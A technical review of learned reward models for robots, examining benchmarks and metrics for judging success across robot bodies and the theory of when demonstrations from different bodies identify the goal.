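Examples of failures can show a reward model how the target robot goes wrong. Tian and colleagues put such examples in a general model's prompt. Written descriptions barely improved its agreement with people. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed videos gave a gain of about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples from one task help the model judge another.

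Adding only failed robot clips to the training data can strengthen the spurious link between body and outcome. If all the successes come from humans and all the robot clips are failures, a calibrated classifier gives every robot image a success probability of zero. Reweighting the clips cannot correct this, so the designer also needs some successful robot clips, for example ones recorded under remote control.

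Artificial failures are easier to produce than real ones, but a model learns only a limited distinction from each kind. Liang and colleagues point out that a model trained on rewound videos learns to penalise backward motion, whereas a dropped cup falls while time runs forward. The edits in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* are better suited to removing body cues because they change the object but keep the robot's pose the same, so the model can't predict the label from the pose alone.

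Updating the reward during training helps if the new labels describe what happened. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a policy can reach unfamiliar scenes that a fixed classifier wrongly labels as successes, unless the negative examples cover all possible scenes. The paper proposes asking a person to label a modest number of scenes during training. Smith and colleagues similarly had a person confirm or reject each apparent success.

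Adversarial imitation also updates its reward continually, but it labels even the learner's successes as non-expert, which pushes the discriminator towards irrelevant cues. Żołna and colleagues reduce this problem by restarting an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps, so the learner's data contain fewer successes. Their constraint on early frames could also discourage the discriminator from using skin or metal as a cue, but it can't remove cues that first appear later, such as the way a hand covers the cup during a grasp.

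Resetting an irrelevant feature before scoring removes its influence more directly. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored those instead. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Rendering the scene again without the reset still increased wrong-drawer failures, so it was the reset that limited them.

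To limit body cues, a simulator could put the arm in a standard pose before scoring. *QT-Opt* (2018) describes a physical version for grasping objects from a bin. The robot moves its arm out of view, and the camera takes a picture. The robot then tries to drop the object into the bin, and the system compares a second picture with the first. Of 28 apparent failures analyzed, 3 were successful grasps that the image comparison had missed. Moving the arm away interrupts the task, so this method only works for judging the final outcome.

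Luo and colleagues also propose checking the reward before training. A designer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes and compares the average reward of each kind of failure with that of the executions it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In all nine studies, it correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and seven of those predictions were made before training. To check for body cues, the designer could add a category for attempts in which the arm makes the right motion but the object doesn't move.

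## How well do learned rewards work on robots they have not seen?

The best current reward models distinguish success from failure about as well when a benchmark switches to a different robot. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the models may have been trained on data from that robot, and its videos may be easier to judge.

### What a sound test requires

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a reward for putting a cup on a shelf works on robot B. B must be a held-out embodiment, meaning that the reward's training data can't include B or a near copy of it. New videos of a robot already in the training data can only test whether the reward works under other changes, such as a new room.

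The tasks, scenes and kinds of execution also need to match between the familiar robots and B. If the familiar robots fail in subtle ways and B fails only by dropping the cup, the reward may do better on B just because its failures are easier to spot. In some failures, the arm should make the right movement without the intended effect, since a reward that tracks only the arm can do well when tested only on successes.

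The last step is to train a robot on the reward. Zakka and colleagues did this with held-out bodies on the X-MAGICAL benchmark. On the same benchmark, Mattson and colleagues found that one reward can rank recorded runs better than another and still train a worse policy.

### What the common measures can miss

Pairwise success accuracy compares every successful video of a task with every failed one:

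accuracy = (pairs in which the success scores higher) / (all pairs)

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares successes with failures using the average score over the last 2% of each video. If two successes end at 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures at 0.7 and 0.2, the reward scores the success higher in three of the four pairs, so its accuracy is 75%. A tie counts as an error, which puts coarse scales at a disadvantage. This probably explains why the two RoboReward models, which give whole-number grades from 1 to 5, reach 28% and 31% on the benchmark's standard robots, below the 50% expected from random scores without ties.

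Both videos in a pair show the same robot, so a reward could score every video of B 0.3 lower than it scores the same scene with another robot, and its accuracy on B would not change. The measure therefore tests how sensitive a reward is to the task on each robot, not whether its scores stay the same across robots.

Value-order correlation (VOC) tests whether the score rises during a successful video. Liu and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

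VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of frames and dᵢ is the difference between frame i's rank by score and its rank by time. Four frames with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 have score ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, and VOC is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A reward that ignores the image and returns the fraction of the video that has elapsed, t/T, has a VOC of 1, because its ranks always match the time ranks and so every dᵢ is 0. But it would give the same rising scores to a robot that never touched the cup. Its pairwise accuracy is 0, because every video ends with the same score.

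Cycle-VOC detects rewards that only track elapsed time by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence. It averages the reward's correlation with rising progress in the forward half and its correlation with falling progress in the backward half. A reward that only tracks time keeps rising throughout, so its correlations are 1 and −1, which average to 0. A reward that uses only the current frame gets the same correlation in both halves, so its Cycle-VOC equals its VOC. LIV, a model that scores single images, gets 8.3 out of 100 on both measures on the standard robots. However, playing a video backwards reverses the arm's motion as well as the cup's, so a reward that follows only the arm can still get a high Cycle-VOC.

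Memory-VOC is ordinary VOC on tasks that return to similar-looking scenes, such as pressing a soap dispenser five times. A model can score well by tracking how many presses have happened, but it can also get a perfect score by tracking only elapsed time. A high Memory-VOC is therefore only convincing alongside a high Cycle-VOC.

Policy success is the share of trials in which a robot trained on the reward completes the task. It is the most relevant measure, but it takes the most resources to collect, so samples are usually small. With a true success rate of 70% and 20 trials, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points.

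### A benchmark that changes the robot

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark from 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 simulated and 20 real. The test set has 2,792 recordings, which people made by controlling the robots remotely. In simulation, the standard robot has two ARX arms and the changed robot has two UR5e arms. On real hardware, the standard robot is an AgiBot Genie02 and the changed one has two ARX arms.

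Some recordings contain deliberate errors. In one task, the robot has to put four pens in a holder. After dropping a pen, it may still make the inserting motion with an empty gripper, which makes the failure hard to recognise from the arm's movement alone. In other recordings, the robot tries to correct the error and either succeeds or fails.

Most of the models received no demonstration of the tasks. These include Flora, which grades partial outcomes, and two general models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were prompted to estimate progress. ProcVLM, which is trained to track the steps of a procedure, was adapted here using one demonstration of each task by the standard robot. The table gives scores out of 100, first on the standard robots and then on the changed ones.

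| Model | Success accuracy | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.6 | 96.2 → 96.5 | 89.8 → 78.0 |
| Flora | 90.0 → 91.5 | 94.2 → 93.4 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 90.5 → 81.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 → 89.0 | 93.3 → 93.0 | 88.5 → 88.2 | 52.2 → 40.4 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.3 → 85.4 | 86.1 → 86.8 | 89.4 → 90.0 | 2.4 → −7.6 |
| TOPReward-8B | 67.0 → 73.6 | 81.5 → 89.8 | 38.8 → 43.4 | 39.1 → 81.1 |
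| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 → 71.1 | 93.6 → 93.8 | 25.3 → 54.4 | 90.7 → 92.7 |
| ProcVLM-2B, adapted | 83.0 → 84.0 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 91.2 → 86.1 | 24.0 → 14.9 |

On the standard robots, TOPReward-32B scores much like the clock, with a high VOC and Memory-VOC but a low Cycle-VOC. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora score well on all three metrics, so elapsed time can't explain most of their results.

Success accuracy rose for 13 of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, and the largest fall among the other four was about 3 points. Memory-VOC fell for 12 of the 17, including all the models that were best at recognising success. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising success transfers more easily than keeping track of earlier steps.

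The fall in Memory-VOC is based on only eight tasks, two simulated and six real. Liu and colleagues average the simulated and real tasks separately and give the two averages equal weight, so each simulated task determines a quarter of the score. GPT-6.1 Sol's fall of 11.8 points could therefore come from a 47-point fall on one simulated task. TOPReward-8B's score rose by 42 points instead, but its Cycle-VOC of 43 suggests that it was partly tracking elapsed time, so the rise doesn't show better memory.

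### Why scores can rise on a new robot

A reward model has no obvious reason to do better on a new robot body, so the rise in success accuracy suggests that the two sets of videos differ in difficulty. The pen-holder task shows one reason for this difference. The table gives the number of recordings of each kind.

| Kind of recording | Standard robot | Changed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the usual order | 15 | 10 |
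| Success in another order, with the arms' roles reversed | 40 | 0 |
| Error, then successful correction | 15 | 0 |
| Error, then failed correction | 15 | 0 |
| Error left uncorrected | 15 | 10 |

The standard robot has 70 successes and 30 failures, which make 2,100 success-failure pairs. Only 225 of those (15 × 15, or 11%) compare an ordinary success with an uncorrected error, whereas all 100 of the changed robot's pairs do.

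This difference alone could produce a rise like Robometer's. Suppose every task had the same mix of pairs, and Robometer ordered the simple pairs correctly 85.4% of the time and the others 80.8% of the time on both robots. Its accuracy would be 81.3% on the standard robot and 85.4% on the changed one, even though the robot's body had no effect. Arranging a tea set, the other task whose recordings Liu and colleagues describe in full, shows the same difference between the two robots.

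VOC and Cycle-VOC are fairer comparisons because they use only ordinary successes on both robots. Most of the leading models' scores on these measures changed by less than a point. The largest change was a rise of about 2 points in Flora's Cycle-VOC. This is better evidence of stability than the success accuracies, though it can't rule out a reward that follows the arm.

The benchmark also includes recordings of the standard robot in scenes with new surfaces, lighting and clutter. In the two tasks described in full, these recordings have the same mix as those of the new robot. Of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, 15 had a higher success accuracy with the new robot than with the new scenes. Robometer reached 85.4 with the new robot and 79.1 with the new scenes. For these models and robots, a new body was probably no harder to handle than a new scene.

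Another way to separate difficulty from transfer is to test a model with and without a demonstration by the standard robot. Liu and colleagues did this with ProcVLM and with VLAC, which estimates the progress made between two states. Performance without the demonstration shows how difficult the videos are, and the gain from adding it shows how much the demonstration helps.

| Model | Gain in VOC, standard robot | Gain in VOC, changed robot |
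|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM-2B | 40 | 33 |
| VLAC-2B | 58 | 56 |
| VLAC-8B | 46 | 38 |

In each case, the demonstration helped less when it came from a different body, but most of the benefit remained. The gain in success accuracy also shrank for all three models. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since without a demonstration each model already scored higher on the changed robot. ProcVLM's ability to match videos to instructions declined more. It predicted a larger gain in progress for the correct instruction than for any instruction from another task in 59.7% of successful videos on the standard robots and 48.5% on the changed ones.

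### Does the model already know the robot?

For a model that receives no demonstration, only the robots in its own training data matter, so the benchmark's standard robot has no special status.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of its roughly one million training recordings. Of these recordings, 216,911 come from the AgiBot G1, made by the same company as the Genie02, and a smaller set includes some from the UR5, the predecessor of the UR5e. No source is labelled as using ARX arms, although the mixed collections could contain some.

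For Robometer, the change of robot therefore seems to go in opposite directions in the two halves of the benchmark. In simulation it goes from an apparently unfamiliar arm to one that closely resembles an arm in the training data, while on real hardware it goes from a robot related to one in the training data to the apparently unfamiliar arm. Averaging the two halves could cancel out a real effect of familiarity. Only the real-hardware half is a plausible test of a held-out body, and even there the evidence that the body was held out is the absence of a label.

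The training data of the general models is harder to check. Anthropic, for example, describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5, another model in the comparison, only in broad terms. Nobody outside the companies that trained these models can confirm that a commercially available robot was absent from the data. A safer test would use a robot body built or simulated after the model's training ended.

Liu and colleagues film each execution with one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, so replacing the robot probably changes the viewpoint too. The benchmark has no setting that moves the cameras while keeping the same body. The tests with AnyviewMeter and DiTaR showed that a change of camera alone can alter a reward, so any effect of the new robot could come partly from its new view of the table. The two changes could also partly offset each other, for example if the new head camera gives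 a clearer view of the objects.

### Uneven errors on familiar robots

Even familiar robots can differ widely in how well a model judges them. *RoboReward*'s benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot, with grades that people have checked. It measures the average distance between the model's grade r̂ and the correct grade r:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

A model's error is the average difference between its grades and the correct ones. If it gives grades of 4, 2 and 5 to executions that deserve 5, 2 and 3, it is off by 1, 0 and 2, so its error is 1. The best model's error on one two-armed robot was 1.394 points, about twice its overall error. A model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if the five grades were equally common, so the best model's grades for that robot may have been no better than a fixed guess.

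This gap can't be attributed to the robot's body alone, because each research group's recordings also differ in tasks, rooms and cameras, and two-armed tasks may be harder to grade. The benchmark also takes its test recordings from the same collections as the training data, so it mainly tests how well rewards work on new task attempts rather than on new robot bodies.

*RoboReward* found a correlation between reward accuracy and policy performance on three simulated tasks, but it measured accuracy on recordings of those same tasks. The correlation doesn't show that accuracy on one robot predicts how well another will learn.

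### Robometer on three unfamiliar robots

Liang and colleagues come closer to a held-out test. They recorded new videos at three universities with five kinds of robot and human hands. Three of the robots, the SO-101, the two-armed Koch and the Trossen, are absent from Robometer's training data. But of the 571 robot recordings they break down, only 207 show these three, while 328 show the Franka arm, which is common in the training data. Most of this "out-of-distribution" test therefore shows robots from the training data in new places.

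Robometer's VOC was 0.94 on these recordings and 0.92 on new recordings from its training sources. Again, the supposedly harder set produced the higher score. (These values aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, which also depends on how evenly the score rises. Four frames scored 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 get 1 by Spearman's formula and 0.88 by Pearson's.)

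An ablation of Robometer shows that VOC can reveal little about failures. Robometer trains on the elapsed time in successful videos and on comparisons that mark the better of two executions. The table shows the results as Liang and colleagues added the comparisons. Kendall's tau here is calculated from the final scores of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success score minus failure score |
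|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC barely changed, while Kendall's tau doubled and the gap between successes and failures grew fourfold. Someone looking only at VOC would have concluded that the failed attempts did not help.

Robometer's most striking policy gain was on a Franka, a robot in its training data, so the result shows that the reward works in a new setting but not that it works on a new body. The policy practised with Robometer's reward for up to 45 minutes. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task, compared with 55% when it practised with RoboReward's grades. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer's reward and did not improve with RoboReward's grades.

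The SO-101 result does test the reward on a robot it was not trained on. Liang and colleagues trained policies for two tasks on a fixed mixture of good and poor demonstrations, using the reward to judge which actions were worth copying. These policies succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as the best alternative for each task, over 20 trials per policy. On the Trossen, Robometer selected useful clips from unlabelled recordings, and policies trained on those clips succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as the best alternative across two tasks.

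Together, these two results are the strongest evidence here that a general-purpose reward model can help an unfamiliar robot. But both policies learned from existing recordings, so neither robot could explore and find scenes that the reward overrates, as a simulated robot did when Robometer's reward led it to open the wrong drawer. The experiments also didn't include a version of Robometer trained on the SO-101 or Trossen, so they don't show how much the unfamiliar body reduced performance.

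### Policy gains from an inaccurate progress score

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also trained policies on a general-purpose reward. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and used each frame's position in time, from 0 to 1, as its progress label. Their progress model's average error on new videos was 0.302, down from 0.378 before training.

If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.273. Yet the trained model's reward improved a policy's average success on new simulated tasks, which a constant reward could not have done. On four real tasks with two kinds of robot, weighting demonstrations with the same model also produced better policies than ordinary training on them. Average error against time labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward can improve a policy.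 Wu and colleagues describe the simulated tasks, but not the robots, as held out, so their results concern transfer to new tasks more than to new bodies.

### Varying the body and the camera

A better test would vary the body and the camera separately and then together. Suppose a reward trained on body A and camera 1 has these success accuracies:

| | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Body A | 90 | 84 |
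| Body B | 85 | 60 |

The new body alone lowers the score by 5 points and the new camera alone lowers it by 6. Together they lower it by 30, which is 19 more than the sum. This could happen if B's bulkier arm hides the cup from camera 2 but not from camera 1. A benchmark that changes the robot and its cameras at once would show only the fall from 90 to 60, and readers could attribute all of it to the body. Testing the body and the camera only separately would miss the extra 19-point drop.

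Researchers could fill in the table by filming every execution with both cameras on fixed stands. Each row would then compare two views of the same events. For each column, both bodies would need the same tasks, starting positions and numbers of each kind of success and failure. Wrist cameras move with the arm, so the camera and the arm are easiest to vary separately in a simulator.

Matching the recordings may still leave one robot easier to judge than the other. Training a second reward on B, with the same amount of data, can correct for this. Let S(i, j) be the accuracy of a reward trained on body i and tested on body j, with the camera fixed. The average loss from changing the body is

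½ [ S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A) ].

Suppose a reward trained on robot A scores 81 on A and 85 on robot B, while a reward trained on B scores 93 on B and 74 on A. The average loss from transfer is (81 + 93 − 85 − 74)/2 = 7.5 points. The first reward's scores don't show this loss because B's videos are easier for both rewards. The calculation assumes that they are easier by about the same amount for each reward. Researchers can't use this method with a closed commercial model because they don't control its training data.

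The comparison should also include pairs from different robots, such as a success by robot A and a failure by robot B. These pairs show whether one robot's scores are higher than the other's by a constant amount, which the usual accuracy does not measure.

The last step is to train policies on B, the unseen robot, with the reward frozen, and compare them with two other policies on B. One is trained on the true success signal, to show whether B can learn the task. The other is trained on a reward learned with data from B, to show how much that data helps. If B fails with both learned rewards but succeeds with the true signal, the problem is the reward method rather than the new body. Testing every combination of body and camera on physical robots would be expensive, so researchers could run the full set in simulation and repeat only the combination of new body and new camera, with its two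 comparisons, on real hardware.

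## When do demonstrations from different bodies reveal the goal?

Demonstrations from different bodies reveal the goal only if every wrong goal would have made at least one of the bodies act differently. A test on a new robot can expose a bad reward, but it doesn't show whether a better method could have learned a good one from the same data. If two rewards predict the same demonstrations, more footage of the same kind won't distinguish them, which is the problem of identifiability.

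Some of the remaining ambiguity may be harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what the data leave open with what the application can tolerate. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, assuming unlimited demonstrations, and let g(R) be what the designer wants to compute, such as the best policy for a new robot. With R* as the true reward, the data are sufficient if

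f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*) for every reward R′.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The best-known source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It turns a reward r into

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. When the discounted rewards of a long trial are added up, each γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

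This holds for any body as long as the reward depends on the next state that body actually reaches. It can fail when a method learns a reward r̂(s, a) from states and motor commands alone. The shaping term is then γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the state that the command produced on the demonstrator's body, so the learned reward depends on the demonstrator's dynamics.

Suppose a cup is on a table, and a robot has two commands, which turn its shoulder motor forwards or backwards. On the demonstrator, "forwards" puts the cup on the shelf and "backwards" drops it on the floor. The cup then stays where it is. The true reward is 1 for each step with the cup on the shelf, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be the highest discounted total reward available from each state, which is 10 on the shelf, 9 on the table and 0 on the floor.

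| State and command | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table, forwards | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Table, backwards | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Shelf, either command | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Floor, either command | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

Turning the motor forwards is the demonstrator's best action under both rewards. If the learner's motor is mounted the other way round, "forwards" drops the cup. The shaped reward still penalises "backwards" by 9, so the learner turns the motor forwards and drops the cup.

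A reward computed from video doesn't depend on commands, so it can't be wrong in this way. It can still be wrong about events that the demonstrator's body can't produce because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, changing the reward for an impossible transition never affects behaviour. For example, if a gripper holding a cup by its rim can swing it in a way that no hand can, videos of hands don't constrain the reward for that swing.

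### Separating the goal from the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the shaping during training. Their method, AIRL, alternates between a policy and a discriminator, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a special form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) ), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in state s. The network g should learn the goal, and h should learn the shaping. To train a new robot, the designer keeps g and discards h. Unlike GAIL's reward, f stays informative once imitation succeeds. D = 0.5 then means that exp(f) = π(a | s), so f still reflects the expert's preferences.

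Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if training reaches its optimum and several conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, and each action must have a predictable result. The expert must maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, so it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others. The dynamics must also be "decomposable", which means that a chain of links must connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

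The two-command example violates the last condition. The cup can move from the table to the shelf or the floor, so those two states are linked, but no command moves the cup to the table or keeps it there. A learned reward could add 2 for each step with the cup on the table without changing the demonstrator's behavior, because both of its commands immediately move the cup off the table. A new robot that could also wait would earn 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 by waiting forever and only 2 + 9 = 11 by moving the cup to the shelf. If the demonstrator also had a command for leaving the cup where it was, all three states would be linked, and its preference for moving the cup would rule out the bonus.

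Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that links alone are not always enough to reveal an agent's goal. If the agent has only one action and its results are random, every state may be linked, but the agent never makes a choice that could reveal the goal. In their corrected version, linking is necessary and sufficient when results are predictable, or when the agent has enough actions with independent effects.

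Fu and colleagues tested whether a reward learned with AIRL transfers to a changed body. They learned the reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. Trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the altered ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its back legs, scoring 130.3 on average. This was less than half the 315.5 reached by training on the true reward, but an earlier adversarial method scored below −40, and a policy copied from the intact ant by GAIL scored −58.8.

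In an imitation test without transfer, the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's score on a running robot from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

### What a second demonstrator adds

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what one demonstrator leaves open. They assume an expert who maximises reward plus λ times entropy, so that the frequencies of its actions reveal how strongly it prefers each one. Even if its whole policy π is known, any function v of the state gives a reward that explains it:

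r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s, a ]

The function v is then the expert's value function, the total the expert expects to collect from each state onwards, so one number per state remains free. The two-command example has six rewards, one for each of the two commands in each of three states. The policy supplies three independent probabilities, which leaves three numbers free.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics has to fit the same r. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

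w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[ w₁(s′) | s, a ] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[ w₂(s′) | s, a ] for all s and a

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that one demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal. The condition means that only a constant change can escape both demonstrators.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a rank test for whether two demonstrators reveal the reward. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the two demonstrators' transition probabilities, and then stacks the resulting blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

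In the cup example, suppose the second demonstrator is the robot with the reversed motor. It turns its motor backwards to put the cup on the shelf, which rules out the shaped reward listed above. But the matrix has rank 4, and the condition requires rank 5. The reward for having the cup on the table is still undetermined because both robots immediately move it off. A third command that leaves the cup on the table for one robot but puts it on the shelf for the other would raise the rank to 5.

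Two demonstrators with the same body can also be enough to reveal the goal if one is more patient than the other, so that γ₁ and γ₂ differ. However, a video doesn't show a person's discount factor. In a small example with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that every assumed pair of discount factors led to a reward that explained both experts perfectly, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

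Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can resolve the ambiguity in the reward if the state includes something that no action affects, such as the daylight in the room. A bonus for a bright room would never change what any demonstrator does. The bonus is harmless for a new robot that can't affect the light, but it might mislead one that can switch on a lamp.

Transferring a reward to one particular robot doesn't require identifying the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that two demonstrators are enough exactly when watching an expert with the new robot's dynamics would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent, four experts with different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous.

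### Demonstrators can be too similar

All these results assume exact knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. With a finite number of demonstrations, a method can only find a reward for which the demonstrators are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be the exact opposite of the true one.

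One example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The first expert moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. The second moves there with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The pair satisfies the rank condition for any β above zero. But the first expert has no influence over the next state and the second has almost none, so their behaviour hardly depends on their reward. The negative of the true reward therefore explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. An agent that optimizes this negated reward behaves poorly in a third environment, where it can decide whether to leave state 1.

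Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The reward changes that one demonstrator cannot reveal form a subspace, the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions. The second principal angle θ₂ between the two demonstrators' subspaces measures how far they differ, apart from the constant changes that both contain. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward is within

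ε = ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

of optimal for the true reward under any dynamics. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the entropy bonus. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this bound about 91 times larger. The constants can make it very loose, so it is more useful as an explanation than as a prediction for a real robot. In gridworld experiments with up to a million demonstrations per expert, transfer did improve as stronger winds from different directions made the experts' dynamics less alike.

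They also prove a bound for a single demonstrator, which becomes tighter as the learner's dynamics approach the demonstrator's. A designer can therefore use either one demonstrator that moves much like the learner or several that move very differently from each other. Demonstrations from two nearly identical arms give little assurance that the reward will transfer to a learner that resembles neither.

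### Why these theorems don't cover video

The theorems use the probability of every action in every state, but video doesn't record actions. AIRL also needs the expert's actions, because its discriminator evaluates π(a | s) at those actions. An observer who doesn't know which actions were possible can't tell a preference from a limitation. A person who puts a cup on the lower shelf may want it there or may be unable to reach the upper one.

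Both demonstrators must also have the same possible states and actions. The altered ant meets this condition because it has the same joints as before, but a hand and a two-finger gripper do not. The theorems also require the state to be known, but Mehta and colleagues note that this is rarely true of a real robot.

Finally, the demonstrators must have the same goal and be good at achieving it. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow their idealised model. Someone may put the cup near the edge of the shelf because reaching further is tiring, but a robot's motors don't tire. A method that assumes a common reward could then mistake avoiding this discomfort for part of the task.

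### Matching states across bodies

Applying a reward learned from a hand to a gripper requires knowing which gripper states correspond to which hand states. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) defines when such a map exists. The behaviour of an optimal policy can be drawn as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. A reduction maps one body's states and actions to another's while preserving this structure, and two problems are alignable if there is a reduction between them. A policy for one can then be adapted to the other.

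A hand and a gripper that both take the cup from table to air to shelf are easy to align in this sense. If the gripper must rest the cup on a ledge and the hand has no corresponding state or action, a reduction may not exist. Several reductions may also be valid, and the graphs alone don't show which one preserves the meaning of the task.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, look for a correspondence by comparing distances within each body's own state space. They use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which in a common form minimises

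Σ ( d_H(i, i′) − d_R(j, j′) )² Γ(i, j) Γ(i′, j′)

over all pairs of hand states i and i′ and robot states j and j′. The plan Γ(i, j) gives the weight with which hand state i matches robot state j. No term compares a hand state directly with a robot state, so the two spaces can even have different numbers of dimensions. The method turns the resulting plan into a reward for the learner.

Suppose the videos show the cup on a tray, on the table and on the shelf. For both bodies, the table is 1 unit from the tray and from the shelf, and the tray and shelf are 2 units apart. Matching each place to itself preserves all these distances, but so does matching the hand's shelf to the robot's tray and the hand's tray to the robot's shelf. Both matchings get a perfect score, so the method can only determine the correspondence up to a distance-preserving rearrangement, called a symmetry. Matching only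 feature distributions can swap success and failure in a similar way.

An asymmetric task removes the problem. If the shelf is 2 units from the table and the tray is still 1 unit away, the swapped matching has a positive cost. But distances rarely match exactly between real bodies, and if a gripper needs many movements to reach the tray, the wrong matching could have the lower cost. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant of optimal transport that uses a few known pairs as anchors. In the cup example, one pair of images with the cup on the shelf would rule out the swap.

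### Three possible goals for the cup

Even with a perfect correspondence, the demonstrations may fit several goals. Suppose the candidate goals are a cup on the shelf, an open hand beside the shelf, and any object on the shelf. The table applies when every demonstration succeeds and its last frame shows the goal.

| Demonstration | Cup on shelf | Open hand beside shelf | Any object on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
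| A hand places the cup, lets go and stays there | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A gripper does the same | Fits | Depends on the correspondence | Fits |
| A hand places the cup and leaves | Fits | Eliminated | Fits |
| A long stick pushes the cup up a ramp onto the shelf from across the room | Fits | Eliminated | Fits |
| With a book already on the shelf, a hand adds the cup and stays there | Fits | Fits | Eliminated as a reason to act |
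| With a cup and a book on the table, a hand shelves only the book and stays there | Eliminated | Fits | Fits |
| A hand opens beside the empty shelf and stops | Eliminated | Fits | Eliminated |

Whether the gripper's demonstration rules out the second goal depends on how the correspondence matches states between the two bodies. If it matches an open hand to an open gripper, the goal remains possible. If it matches states by the cup's position alone, the reward can't represent that goal, so the designer has excluded it before seeing any data. That choice would be a mistake if the hand's position were part of the task.

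The stick is more informative because, with its body, finishing the task and being near the shelf no longer go together. It still can't show whether the goal involves a cup specifically or any object, and adding more bodies wouldn't help as long as the cup is the only object in the scene. Telling those goals apart requires a different scene, such as one where a cup is added to a shelf that already holds a book. A hand can demonstrate this as well as a robot can.

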